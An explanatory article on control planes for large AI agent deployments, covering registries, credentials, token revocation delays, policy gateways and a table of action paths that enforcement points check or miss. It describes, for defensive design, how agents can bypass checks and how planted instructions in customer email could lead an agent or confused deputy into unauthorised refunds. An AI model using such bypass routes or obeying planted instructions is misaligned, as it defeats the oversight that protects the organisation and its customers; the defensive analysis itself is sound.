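# Control planes for large deployments of AI agents: policy, shared state, audit and the failures of central control

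## What an agent control plane is

An agent control plane is the central system an organisation uses to register its AI agents, decide which actions they may take, coordinate the data they share, divide money and computing capacity among them, and record what they do. Large companies began to build such systems around 2025, as the number of agents in a single firm grew from a handful to hundreds and then thousands. The name comes from computer networking, where engineers have long separated the software that decides where traffic goes from the equipment that carries it.

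### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

A language model takes in text and produces text, so by itself it cannot look up an order or pay anyone. An agent is a program in which the model chooses actions step by step and the ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries them out with tools.

The model and the harness work in a cycle. The harness sends the model its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names one tool and fills in its inputs. For example, it might call "issue refund" with an order number and an amount. The harness passes the request to the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model for the next step. A customer complaint might take five rounds if it is simple and fifty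 if it is complicated.

The *Sierra MCP Gateway Dev Diary* (2026), an engineer's account of connecting agents to company data at the software firm Sierra, says that "even the best model in the most full-featured harness" does mediocre work when it knows nothing about the company. So firms connect their agents to internal systems, and most now do it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. An MCP server offers a set of tools in a standard form, and any harness that follows the standard can list those tools and call them. Connecting 30 agents to 200 tool servers could take as many as 6,000 separate pieces of code without a standard, but takes only 230 with one, because each agent and each server implements the protocol once.

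MCP specifies the form of a tool call and little else. A control plane is meant to answer the questions that DoorDash, the delivery company, still had to work out after the protocol was in place. *How DoorDash Built a Centralized Gateway for AI Agent-Tool Access* (Kodwani and Vlasov, 2026) lists them: which agent may call a tool, for which person or team it is acting, which credential (the password or token that proves a caller's identity) it should use, which tools it should see, how to revoke access, and how anyone finds out afterwards what happened.

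### Control plane and data plane

In older networks, each router both worked out routes and forwarded packets, so changing a rule across the whole network meant reconfiguring many routers. Software-defined networking, which grew out of research at Stanford University in the late 2000s, moved the routing decisions to a central controller. The controller installs rules in the switches, which forward packets according to those rules. The controller belongs to the control plane, the part of a system that decides and configures what may happen, and the switches form the data plane, the part that does the work. In *RFC 7426*, a reference document on the subject, Haleplidis and colleagues say that separating the planes allows faster innovation in both. Earlier proposals of the same kind had failed to catch on, partly because many network engineers thought it risky to make forwarding depend on a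 separate controller that could fail. Outages of agent control planes raise the same concern.

The service mesh applies the idea to software made of many small services that call one another. Each service has a proxy, a program that relays its requests. Istio's *Architecture* describes one such mesh, in which the proxies carry all the traffic between services and form the data plane, while the control plane configures them. Kubernetes, which runs programs across a cluster of machines, works from declared goals. If an operator states that three copies of a program should be running and a controller finds only two, the controller arranges for another. The programs run on other machines, and their work does not pass through the controller.

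Much of this applies directly to agents. Someone writes a rule once, and it takes effect wherever the agents' requests pass. *Designing MCP Gateway* (October 2026), by engineers at the ride-hailing company Uber, describes a system built on this pattern, in which a registry of tools is the control plane and a proxy that carries the requests is the data plane. *Inside Uber's software factory*, a summary of Uber's published material by the software vendor Port, says that the proxy fetches its configuration from the registry on a fixed schedule. Tool calls therefore don't have to wait for the registry, and a short registry failure should not disturb running agents, but a changed setting takes effect only at the next fetch.

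The assumption that a program's behaviour can be read from its code does not transfer to agents. An engineer can read the code of a shop's checkout service and list everything it can request from other services. An agent's code provides no such list because it is mostly harness, which looks much the same whatever the agent is doing. The model generates each request, which depends on the customer's email, the result of the last tool call and, to some extent, chance. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, reports a version of this argument that Cameron Pavey made for the identity company Auth0: sessions and screens confine human users, ordinary services follow fixed paths that an auditor can inspect, and agents fit neither description.

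A rule for an agent therefore has to cover more than a rule for a service in a mesh. "The checkout service may call the payment service" settles most of what matters in a mesh, because the checkout code already fixes what the service will request. A similar rule for a refund agent would settle very little, since refunds of $6 and $6,000 are calls to the same tool. A useful check has to consider the amount, the order and the person behind the request at the moment of the call. The difference is one of degree, because a service that an intruder has taken over also makes calls nobody wrote, and meshes carry access rules partly for that reason. But unforeseen calls are normal for an agent, and the ability to make them is often the reason for using one.

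In *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents*, Mathew, Borole and Huang (2026) draw on their security work at Uber to add two more differences: agents normally act on somebody else's behalf, and they call other agents. In their example, an engineer on duty asks an agent to investigate an alert. A second agent finds that the alert is misconfigured, and a third proposes a change to its threshold. The proposal carries the third agent's name, and nobody can trace it back to the engineer who started the investigation.

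### The five jobs, and one refund

An agent control plane has five jobs:

- Registration: keeping a central list, the registry, of agents and tools, with their owners, versions and permissions.
- Policy: holding rules, written so that software can evaluate them, about which agent may do what, to what and under which conditions, and applying them before an action goes ahead. Cloud providers have begun to sell this part separately, Amazon among them.
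- Shared state: keeping the files, records and memory that several agents read and change from falling into contradiction.
- Allocation of resources: dividing tasks, model capacity and money among agents.
- Audit: recording who acted, on whose authority, what they did and what followed.

Vendors divide the list differently. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* lists eight capabilities, including access control, telemetry (the logs and measurements a system produces) and lifecycle management (testing and releasing new versions). Most of them fit fairly easily into the five. The exception is execution management, which covers running tool calls and retrying failed ones, because the networking definition places that work in the data plane.

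A single transaction shows how the jobs fit together. A hypothetical retailer has 500 agents, 40 of which issue refunds. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

Weeks earlier, an employee in the payments team entered the refund agent in the registry. The entry lists the team as the agent's owner, the versions of its instructions and model, and the three tools it may use, which read orders, read payment history and issue refunds. When the agent presents its credential, the system can match it to that entry. The system would reject an unregistered program at this step.

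Allocation comes next. The complaint joins a queue, and an orchestrator (a component, often itself an agent, that divides up work and assigns it) gives it to an available agent from the 40. Each request the agent's harness sends to the model costs money, which comes out of the payments team's budget. The payment company limits the number of requests it accepts each minute, so the retailer reserves a share for refunds. Otherwise the agents that reconcile the accounts at night could use the whole limit.

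The agent then reads the order record, which is part of the shared state. It shows $60 paid and nothing refunded. Suppose a second agent, dealing with the same customer by phone, refunds the order while the first is still drafting its reply. "Nothing refunded" is now a stale read, a value an agent still relies on after someone else has changed it, and the retailer is about to refund the customer twice. One remedy is to give the order record a version number that goes up with each change, and allow a refund only if the number is still the one the agent saw. Here the customer has not phoned, and the number matches.

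The model produces its tool call to refund $60 on this order. A gateway, the server that relays agents' requests to tools, holds the call while software checks it against the policy. The policy lets refund agents return up to $100, but never more than the customer paid, on orders less than 30 days old. The kettle refund qualifies, so the gateway attaches the retailer's credential for the payment company, which the agent never holds, and sends the call on. If the customer's email had contained a planted instruction to refund $6,000 and the model had followed it, the same policy would have stopped the call, because it limits what the agent can do regardless of the agent's reason for trying.

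The last step is the audit record. It lists the agent and its version, the customer's message that triggered it, the team on whose authority it acted, the order and the amount, the version of the refund policy that allowed the payment, and the payment company's confirmation. Six months later, an accountant can use that record to see why the company paid out $60.

Few systems do all five jobs in one place. The DoorDash gateway that Kodwani and Vlasov describe handles registration, policy, audit and part of allocation, since it limits how often agents may call a tool and attributes the costs to teams. For its customer-facing assistant, DoorDash keeps shared state in a separate group of services, built once for all its agent teams, which hold the state of each session and a memory of each consumer. A common store does not by itself settle what happens when two agents change the same data at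 the same moment. Handling such conflicts is probably the job that a buyer of a control plane is most likely to find missing.

### Three things with one name

People use "control plane" for at least three kinds of software, and a buyer who confuses them may buy a dashboard expecting it to block agents' actions.

A management console is a set of screens, usually with a programming interface behind them, where staff register agents, set rules and view activity. Microsoft's Agent 365 is largely a management console. Agents' requests do not normally pass through the console, so if it goes down, the agents carry on under their existing rules, but staff cannot change anything until it comes back.

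A gateway sits in the path of requests. It can refuse, alter or record a call because the call has, or should have, no other route to the tool. If the gateway goes down, either the agents stop or their actions go through unchecked. Mathew and colleagues explain that Uber runs two gateways. One sits between agents and tools. The other sits between agents and the outside companies whose models they use, and software there also looks for attempts to manipulate the model and removes personal data.

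The orchestrator assigns tasks to agents but does not decide what is permitted. DoorDash's consumer assistant separates these two functions. A gateway authenticates the customer and translates the request into the platform's own format. An orchestrator then picks the specialist agent for that turn of the conversation, such as the one for finding restaurants or the one for groceries. An orchestrator is often a language model itself and can choose badly. If it hands the kettle complaint to an agent that manages stock, the policy should still prevent that agent from paying anybody.

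People who build these systems use the term "control plane" loosely. Kodwani and Vlasov call their proxy the data plane and their registry the control plane's source of truth, but in the same article they call the whole gateway "the control plane for the agent ecosystem". In the talk transcribed as *How Uber Runs 60K AI Agents*, Uber's speakers applied the term to the gateway and registry together, but the company's engineers later used it only for the registry. IBM also counts assigning tasks as control-plane work. The narrow sense, which covers only the registry, is more useful when something breaks because it distinguishes a failure that stops operators from changing the rules from one that stops agents from acting. A practical test for any product sold as a control plane is whether an agent's request must pass through it before taking effect.

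### Why Uber and DoorDash centralised

Uber had more than 10,000 internal services, each with its own interface and access rules, before it had many agents. Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP* reports figures that two Uber managers, Meghana Somasundara and Rush Tehrani, gave at a conference in 2026: more than 1,500 agents active each month, 60,000 executions a week, and over 90% of the company's 5,000-plus engineers using AI tools monthly.

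They described three problems the company had before the gateway. Teams had no common way to build and run connections to the services, so they built hundreds in parallel, most of which could not be reused. The company could not see which agents were calling what or reading whose data. On this point, Somasundara said that agents "break things faster" than people do. Finally, engineers and agents had no way to find vetted tools, which matters because a poor tool makes the agent using it worse even when nothing visibly fails.

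Uber's solution was a single gateway and a single registry for everything, with most registry entries generated automatically. Software scans the formal interface definitions that Uber's services already publish, and a language model drafts a tool description from each. Every new tool starts disabled, and the team that owns the service decides whether to enable it. A security scan checks changes to a description before they take effect, and Uber checks outside vendors' servers more strictly than its own.

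The figures from the talk are best read as orders of magnitude. One speaker gave 1,500 agents active monthly, while the other said there were "thousands" on a single building tool. Uber's *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* reports that weekly agent requests then grew 9.4-fold between February and August 2026, so the talk's count of executions is almost certainly out of date. Uber said on 1 October that the gateway had over 800 MCP servers and 5,000 tools. The abstract of a November talk, QCon San Francisco's *Running Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (2026), gives a figure of more than 1,000 servers, and Port points out that Uber has not said what it counts as a server.

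DoorDash adopted the same design mainly because of problems with the code around each connection, rather than difficulty finding tools. Each team that connected an agent to a tool wrote its own login procedure, stored its own secrets, set its own limits and kept its own logs, if any. Outside vendors' servers also offered hundreds of tools, including administrative and destructive ones, to agents that needed perhaps five. The company's gateway now holds the credentials, so agents never handle them. It also groups approved tools by task, so a coding agent connects to one address and sees a selection for code, tickets, logs and documentation. Kodwani and Vlasov report that the deployment has more than 200 MCP servers with thousands of tools, over 30 agents and services that thousands of employees use, and millions of tool calls a week.

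Both accounts come from the companies that built the systems, and they measure adoption. Neither gives the number of harmful actions before and after the gateway was introduced, so they are good evidence that a central gateway can carry this much traffic and that teams will use it, but weaker evidence that it prevents damage. Kodwani and Vlasov acknowledge that teams will connect directly to a tool if that is easier, which is why registering a server at DoorDash takes minutes and needs no ticket. If agents can bypass the gateway, its owners get a false picture of what those agents are doing.

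Companies can face pressure to centralise well before they reach Uber's size. Engineers at the social media company Snap first ran approved tool servers on their own machines. According to Snap's *MCP Gateway*, this worked for a small set of servers but became difficult once there were more than ten. A hosted gateway replaced this setup and now provides access to over 60 servers and 1,100 tools. In the week to 11 October 2026, employees and the company's main assistant made about 1.6 million tool calls through it, and a chart in the same article shows automated workloads adding roughly 10 million calls a week.

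### The retailer in numbers

The invented retailer is at the upper end of this range. Each of its 500 agents makes four tool calls a minute, for a total of 2,000 a minute, or about 33 a second. Around the clock, that comes to just over 20 million calls a week, which is more than Snap's total but of the same order of magnitude. At the time of the talk, an average Uber agent ran about 40 times a week, whenever somebody had a task for it, whereas the retailer's agents are always on. They answer customers, watch stock, adjust prices and place orders with suppliers, reading and changing the same few databases as they work.

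The 40 refund agents are 8% of the total and make 160 of the 2,000 calls a minute. Most of those calls only read data. If one in ten issues a refund, and the average refund is $60, the price of the kettle, the agents pay out $960 a minute, or close to $58,000 an hour.

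## Registering agents, issuing credentials and withdrawing them

A system can't enforce a rule about refund agents unless it can identify which of the programs calling it are refund agents, so registration comes before the other four jobs. Registration also matters when something goes wrong, because to stop an agent, an operator has to know that it exists, which credentials it holds and which other agents it has set to work.

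Microsoft's products are a convenient example because the company documents them publicly and in detail. In November 2025 it announced Agent 365 and opened it to customers in an early-access programme, and general sale began on 1 May 2026. Agent 365 offered a registry, a unique ID for each agent and a way to quarantine unapproved agents. The IDs come from a companion product, Entra Agent ID, which is part of the Entra service that many companies already use for employееs' sign-ins.

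### How agents get into the registry

The simplest way to register an agent is for its builder to declare it. *Agent 365* (Mani and Bandyopadhyay, 2026), a presentation by two of the product's managers, describes a single approval process in which IT staff admit an agent and apply a standard set of policies to it. Declared entries tend to be informative because the builder knows what the agent is for, but some builders won't bother to declare their agents.

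With synchronisation, an administrator connects the registry once to another platform where staff build agents, and the registry copies that platform's list of agents. At the May launch, this worked in preview for Amazon's and Google's platforms. Microsoft (2026) announced on 17 November that connected agents would also receive Entra identities automatically. The rollout covers Salesforce, Databricks, Anthropic, OpenAI and several others, and should finish in December.

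Neither method finds agents that employees have installed on their laptops. For those, Microsoft relies on the software companies already use to manage and protect their computers. Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance* explains that discovery started with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a personal computer, and that administrators can block the common ways of running it. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) covers discovering "supported" local agents, so an unfamiliar program may well stay hidden.

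An organisation can find some unregistered agents by comparing the registry with other records. The retailer could check its 500 entries against the accounts on its model providers' bills, the credentials the payment company saw that month, and the programs that have signed in to its identity service. Anything missing from the registry is either an unregistered agent or ordinary software, and somebody has to find out which. That can be hard even within one vendor's products. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, earlier versions of its agent-building tools may have created agents as ordinary application identities, with at most a tag marking them as agents.

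By November, organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365. Synchronisation can add an agent without anyone reviewing it, so the figure is better evidence of how fast inventories grow than of how many agents are under control.

### What an entry needs to hold

A useful entry contains whatever a stranger would need at two in the morning when the agent is misbehaving. For one of the retailer's refund agents, it might look like this:

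| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Payments team, with a named engineer | Someone who can repair the agent |
| Sponsor | Manager of customer refunds | Someone who knows whether the business still needs it |
| Purpose | Refund damaged or missing goods | Makes out-of-place actions recognisable |
| Version | Instructions, model and harness | Links a change in behaviour to a release |
| Tools | Read orders, read payment history, issue refunds | Shows what the agent can affect |
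| Credentials | Where each one is kept and how long it lasts | The list to cancel |
| Connections | Orchestrator, sub-agents, scheduled jobs | Everything else to stop |
| Expiry | 31 March, unless the sponsor renews it | Removes forgotten agents |

Entra also separates owners, who handle the technical side, from sponsors, who make decisions about the agent's lifecycle. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), from a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that sponsors can disable an agent but can't re-enable it. This seems sensible, because a sponsor who sees something odd can stop the agent at once, and after a false alarm the agent is down only until someone reaches an owner or administrator.

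Registry entries go out of date as people change jobs. Microsoft has added a workflow that transfers sponsorship when a sponsor moves or leaves, and Agent 365 has rules that flag ownerless agents and expire inactive ones. The inactivity rule could, however, expire a useful agent that helps close the annual accounts and is idle for most of the year. Asking sponsors to reconfirm their agents periodically, which Entra's lifecycle policies also allow, would avoid this.

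Agents can come to depend on the registry to run. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026), a notice dated 1 May, told customers that the company would begin retiring an older registration interface on 15 June. Agents registered only through that interface would stop working unless customers re-registered them in time, even if nothing was wrong with the agents' own code.

### Whose authority the agent uses

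An agent's credential determines what other systems let it do and whose name appears in their logs. There are three common arrangements.

With a shared service account, several programs sign in under one name. The retailer could set up one account for all 40 refund agents in an afternoon. But if one agent made a string of bad payments, the payment company's log would list all 40 under the same name, and staff would have to match timestamps against the agents' own logs to identify it. The account also needs every permission that any of the 40 needs, which increases the harm each agent can do. Disabling the account stops the 39 working agents along with the faulty one.

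Delegated access lets an agent use the rights of the person it is helping. The agent gives the identity service its own credential and the user's token (a signed, time-limited credential), and receives a new token for one resource. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards in this field, explains that the new token can name the user and the agent separately, which identifies the request as coming from an agent acting for the user. If a log records only the user's name, the agent's mistakes appear to be the user's. The possible harm depends on the user's rights. A finance director's agent may be able to approve invoices when the director only wanted a summary of them, unless someone has narrowed the token's permissions. Delegation also fails for overnight jobs, because no user is present to delegate access.

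An agent with its own identity appears under its own name and has only the permissions somebody gave it. An operator can disable it without affecting anything else. This suits the refund agents, which answer customers rather than employees. But the log no longer shows who asked for the action, so the system has to record that separately. Permissions also accumulate, and Microsoft (2026) warns that agents inherit unnecessary privileges and persistent access. In November it began a preview that lets agents use an existing feature, which grants powerful permissions only while a task needs them.

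From its May launch, Agent 365 supported delegated agents, which act for a user, and agents that work in the background under their own identities. Agents that take part in team workflows were still in preview. Some of these have full user accounts, with a mailbox and an entry in the staff directory. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*, Entra's access rules apply to the user when an agent acts for a user, and to the agent when it acts for itself. Administrators cannot target individual agents that have user accounts, only all of them as a group.

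Separate identities don't always mean separate secrets. Entra creates each agent identity from a template called a blueprint, so an administrator can disable every agent of one kind together. In tests for Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), the tester could add credentials to the blueprint but not to an individual agent. The blueprint signs in and obtains an exchange token for a particular agent, which the agent trades for access to a resource. If the retailer made all 40 refund agents from one blueprint, each would have its own name in the logs, but a thief with the blueprint's credential could presumably obtain tokens for any of them. (The role that administers these identities had a flaw of its own in 2026, which belongs with the theft of the control plane's powers.)

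Entra's rules also have no effect on an agent that uses an API key (a fixed string that a service accepts as proof of identity), because the agent never requests a token from Entra. The remedy is to keep such keys in the gateway, as DoorDash chose to do.

### When one agent asks another

Suppose an employee in customer service, who may refund up to $100, asks agent A to settle a complaint about a $60 kettle. Agent A can't make payments, so it asks agent B. Agent B works for the finance department and may pay out up to $5,000 because it also settles disputes with suppliers.

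The authority should shrink at each step, which engineers call attenuation. Suppose the employee can refund up to $100 on any order. The employee passes A the right to arrange a refund of up to $60 on this order, and A passes B the right to make one such payment within the next ten minutes. B may do only what falls within all the limits. The most B can pay is therefore the smallest of $100, $60 and $5,000, which is $60.

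B can be misused if it acts with its own wider rights. If an instruction planted in the customer's email leads A to ask for $4,000, B pays because that amount is within its limit. Neither the employee nor A could have made that payment, but every credential was valid, and the payment company's log shows B making a payment it was allowed to make. Security engineers call a program in B's position a confused deputy because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Permission to read also carries risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a browser agent that may read one page and should not thereby gain the power to submit forms or send data out.

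Current standards can record a chain of delegation but don't narrow the authority passed along it. OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access, has an extension called Token Exchange whose tokens can list each party that acted, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out. The extension doesn't automatically reduce authority at each step. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a new protocol, starts from the claim that nothing verifies, constrains or records a delegation from one agent to another. This overstates the gap, because tokens can already record one. *AI Identity* adds that no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain trace it back to the person who started it.

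*AIP* solves this with a token that agents pass along. Each agent can add restrictions but can't remove existing ones, and cryptographic signatures let the final service check the whole series of additions. If A had added "this order, $60" to the token, B could not have used it to pay $4,000. But the payment service must accept only this token, because otherwise B could pay with its own standing credential.

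Signatures also don't determine which restrictions A should add. If a language model picks the scope, it may pick one that is too wide. The software then needs a way to decide whether one permission is narrower than another, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats this as specific to each field of work. A $60 limit is narrower than a $100 limit, but it is less clear whether permission to cancel an order is narrower than permission to refund it. Somebody at the retailer has to decide that in advance. Even correct limits on single actions leave gaps, because two refunds of $60 on the same kettle each satisfy a $60 limit. *Bounded Agents* argues for authorisation that also takes account of what the agent has already done.

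### Where the standards stand

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on agent identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST (2026) asked companies which standards they use, how they identify and authorise agents, and how they ensure that nobody can later deny an agent's action. The consultancy IDMWORKS reports that NIST also launched a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative that month, partly to research agent authentication.

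The draft drew over 600 formal responses. According to the programme entry for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session by a co-author of the draft, a project to demonstrate how agents can be identified and authorised was still being planned on 10 November. A buyer therefore can't yet compare a product with a finished NIST reference design. A more practical test is to send a request through two agents and check what the last service in the chain can verify.

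The standards for withdrawing access are more developed. The OpenID Foundation, an industry body, has a specification, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, that lets identity services and resources notify each other of security events. Microsoft already uses it, though with large gaps in coverage.

### How long a withdrawn credential keeps working

Withdrawal is slow because resources can check most tokens without contacting the identity service. The service signs each token and writes an expiry time into it, and the resource checks both itself, which keeps requests fast. Disabling an agent in Entra stops it from getting new tokens, but a resource that checks only the signature and the time will accept the old one until it expires.

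The number of calls an agent can still make is its call rate multiplied by the time left on the token. At four calls a minute, a token valid for 60 minutes permits up to 240 further calls, and one valid for five minutes permits 20. If the withdrawal comes at a random point in the token's life, the average is half that. For the retailer, where one call in ten issues a refund of $60, the worst cases are:

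| Time until access ends | Further calls by one agent | Refunds by one agent | Refunds by all 40 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 minutes | 240 | $1,440 | $57,600 |
| 15 minutes | 60 | $360 | $14,400 |
| 5 minutes | 20 | $120 | $4,800 |

Live notification can end access much sooner. Wiggers (2026), in *Microsoft Entra ID under the hood*, signed the same user in to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, through two clients. The clients differed only in a line of configuration declaring that the first could handle live revocation. The first received a token valid for 1,439 minutes, and the second received one valid for 65. When Wiggers revoked the user's sessions, the first client lost access after four seconds. The second kept working until its token expired, which would allow up to 260 calls at the retailer's rate.

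The four-second delay comes from one trial with a human user's sessions, and Microsoft warns that delays can reach 15 minutes. The notification is essential because the token lasts so long. If it never arrived, an agent with 1,439 minutes left on its token could make over 5,700 calls.

Coverage is even narrower for software. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, live revocation works only for requests sent to Microsoft Graph and excludes managed identities, a common type whose secrets Microsoft looks after. It does not cover the retailer's payment company. A published list of cancelled tokens might have helped such outside services, but Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) notes that a proposal for one expired without becoming a standard.

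That leaves short-lived tokens or a gateway. If all 500 agents renew a token every five minutes, the identity service handles 100 renewals a minute instead of about eight, and several times that if each tool needs its own token. That load is trivial. The drawback is that healthy agents start to lose access almost as soon as the identity service fails, and all of them lose it within five minutes. A gateway that holds the payment credential can refuse a disabled agent's next call if it checks the agent's status on every call. If it copies the registry on a schedule, as Uber's does, the delay can be as long as the interval between copies.

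### Stopping the rest of its work

Even an instant cut-off reaches only calls made with that credential. By then a refund agent may have put tasks in a queue, asked other agents for help and set a job to run overnight. (Payments that have already gone out are a matter of repairing shared data.)

Queued tasks need a check when a worker picks them up, because the authority behind a task may no longer be valid by then. If the operator has withdrawn an agent, the handling of its queued complaints depends on the reason. If the agent was faulty, the orchestrator should reassign them to the other 39 agents. If an attacker was feeding it false complaints, reassignment would pass those to other agents, so the queue should hold them all for a person to review.

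Withdrawing authority from sub-agents is harder, since B may be doing legitimate work for others while it finishes a job for A. VERA, a research system described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), treats each delegation as a link in a graph and cuts individual links. B loses what it received from A but stays available to anyone with another valid path to it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) instead requires a parent agent to keep proving that it is still live, and its sub-agents lose their authority when the proofs stop. If authority expired one minute after the last proof, an orphaned sub-agent could make about four more calls. Healthy sub-agents also lose their authority when their parent crashes.

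Operators sometimes have reason to suspect an agent before they are ready to withdraw it. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) proposes that a security event affecting one agent in a workflow should be able to trigger restrictions on the others, even while all their credentials remain valid.

A scheduled job that requests a new token under the disabled identity will fail, but one that uses an API key or a shared account will still run, so the registry entry should list the agent's schedules and all its credentials. The operator should also delete or pause the schedule. Otherwise the job will resume as soon as someone re-enables the agent, and it may also try to make up the runs it missed.

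An emergency stop for the whole organisation raises the same problem of coverage. In Entra it takes three separate policies: one blocks agents that use their own identities, another blocks agents with user accounts, and the third stops people from signing in to agents, which blocks delegated work. An administrator who enforces only the first will leave many agents running. Microsoft recommends trying the policies in report-only mode, which shows what they would block, before enforcing them. Because that mode doesn't stop any agents, the retailer would need to do this testing before an emergency.

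Microsoft cautions that a broad stop may cause existing agents to fail without a clear explanation, and that teams may respond by rebuilding them under generic application identities, where they are harder to see. Entra Diff also records a warning that disabling a shared blueprint globally can break agents in other organisations that use it.

Vendors have been adding narrower controls. Until August 2026, GitHub's emergency controls acted on all of a user's credentials at once. Administrators can now revoke a single type and leave the rest working (*Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type*, 2026). In November, Microsoft announced controls that restrict a risky agent on an employee's computer while the employee keeps their own access. Both depend on the agent having a credential separate from the person's. If an employee has pasted their own access key into an agent, revoking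 the key locks out both the employee and the agent.

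## Choosing where actions are checked

A rule can be enforced only if something holds the action until it has been checked. Suppose the retailer's gateway caps refunds at $100, and a finance agent reconciles accounts by writing short scripts and running them on its own machine. If a script can reach the payment company directly, it can issue a larger refund without going through the gateway. The gateway's log won't show that refund, even if the policy is correct and the gateway is working.

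A control's coverage is the share of an agent's possible kinds of action that pass through an enforcement point. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies James Anderson's security criteria from the 1970s to agents' tool calls: a check should run on every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. A check that an agent can skip fails the first criterion. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) uses the term voluntary compliance for relying on the agent to consult the policy service, and argues that only a check every action must pass provides a guarantee. Vendors' promises also usually depend on the route an action takes. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises to evaluate every agent action "through" its gateway, so the customer must make sure that actions go through it.

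### Four places for a check

A gateway checks calls on the network between agents and tool servers. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents' actions, notes that a gateway can read the whole structured call, including the tool's name and every input, so it can distinguish a $60 refund from a $6,000 one. The agent needs almost no changes beyond a new address for its tools. But the gateway doesn't have the customer's original message unless the harness passes it along, and it can't check shell commands, local files or connections that bypass it.

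The harness's own permission system decides whether to allow each tool call before it runs. It can inspect the tool's name, the inputs and the session so far, and it covers both local and remote tools. However, it does not check what a tool does after it starts. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a code commit inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. A rule about commits may not match the call that runs the script.

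A policy engine can also run inside the agent's process, as a library that the harness calls before using a tool. Errico considers this the best position for context, since the engine can read the original request, the conversation and the agent's memory. But if a bug or an incomplete installation lets code call a tool without going through the library, that call is not checked.

The fourth position is the operating-system kernel, the core program that other programs must go through to open a file, start a process or connect to a network. On Linux, eBPF lets operators attach small programs to fixed points in the kernel, called hooks. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) explains that the choice of hook determines when a check runs and what it can observe. A kernel check can follow an agent's scripts and the programs they start, but it works with file paths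 and network addresses, so refunds of $60 and $6,000 both appear as an encrypted connection to the payment company. Errico's specification therefore accepts kernel monitoring only as a backstop to a check that has access to the meaning of the action.

Each of the four positions requires control of the network, the agent's code or the machine. A company that rents an agent running on a vendor's servers may control none of these. Errico proposes that such vendors hold each action until the customer's policy service responds, so a buyer should ask whether the vendor offers this.

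Two checks on one agent can cover different routes to the same data. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has permission rules in its harness and an optional sandbox, in which the operating system limits what shell commands can do. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is off by default and doesn't cover the built-in file tools, so a sandbox rule against reading a file doesn't stop the agent from reading it with those tools. The University of Vermont's user guide, *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, says the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything the agent reads. To protect a confidential file, an administrator should write a permission rule that denies reading it. That rule covers the file tools, and according to Anthropic, Claude Code also uses such rules when it configures the sandbox.

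### Fifteen kinds of action, eight designs

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) presents a way to measure coverage. It lists 15 kinds of path by which a harness can turn a model's decision into an effect, and eight designs for controlling them, from no control to enforcement in the kernel. Each design corresponds to at least one system in use.

They then worked out what should happen for each pair of path and design. They call an action checked if its route crosses an enforcement point, and bypassed if it crosses none and nothing blocks it. It counts as prevented if something outside the policy blocks the route, such as a firewall that refuses all outbound connections. Some results depend on how a company has wired its deployment. For three of the designs, the analysis gives these answers to the question of whether the design checks the action:

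| Kind of action | Plain HTTP gateway | Harness permissions | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a tool server over HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a local tool server through a pipe | No | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a tool server through another local channel | No | Yes | Yes |
| Program that a tool call starts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | No | Yes | No |
| Handing work to another agent | Depends | Depends | Yes |
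| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | No | Yes |
| Protocol request other than a tool call | Depends | No | Yes |
| Direct network connection | No | No | Yes |
| Effect of model output without a tool call | No | No | Yes |
| File or network operation by the harness itself | No | No | Yes |
| Request through a helper program on the same machine | No | No | Yes |
| Process that outlives the call that started it | No | No | Yes |
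| Request from a tool server back to the harness | No | No | Yes |
| Task handed to a scheduler or background service | No | No | Depends |

The plain gateway checks one path unconditionally, harness permissions check five, and the kernel position checks 13. No design below the kernel checks any of the paths in the last five rows. Most of the deployed systems that Toyoda and colleagues classified use the narrower designs, and gateways are the largest group.

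These figures count kinds of action, so they don't show how much of an agent's activity a control covers, because an agent might use one path for 99% of its work. They also assume an agent that can use all 15 paths, which fits a coding agent better than the retailer's refund agents, which need only three tools, all on remote servers. If the refund agents run on machines where they can't start programs, write files or connect to anything except the gateway and their model, the plain gateway checks nearly everything they can do. Removing an ability that an agent doesn't need is often the easiest way to improve coverage. The restriction has to apply to the machine, because leaving a tool off the model's list doesn't limit what the harness can do.

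At least one entry in the table looks too pessimistic. Toyoda and colleagues say that harness permissions miss operations by the harness itself, and they cite Claude Code's file tools as an example. But according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, permission rules do control those tools, and the Vermont guide adds that the check happens before the tool runs. The list of paths may also be incomplete, since the researchers compiled it from existing harnesses in discussion with two AI models. A "no" in the table is best treated as a reason to test one's own harness.

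### What happened when they ran the designs

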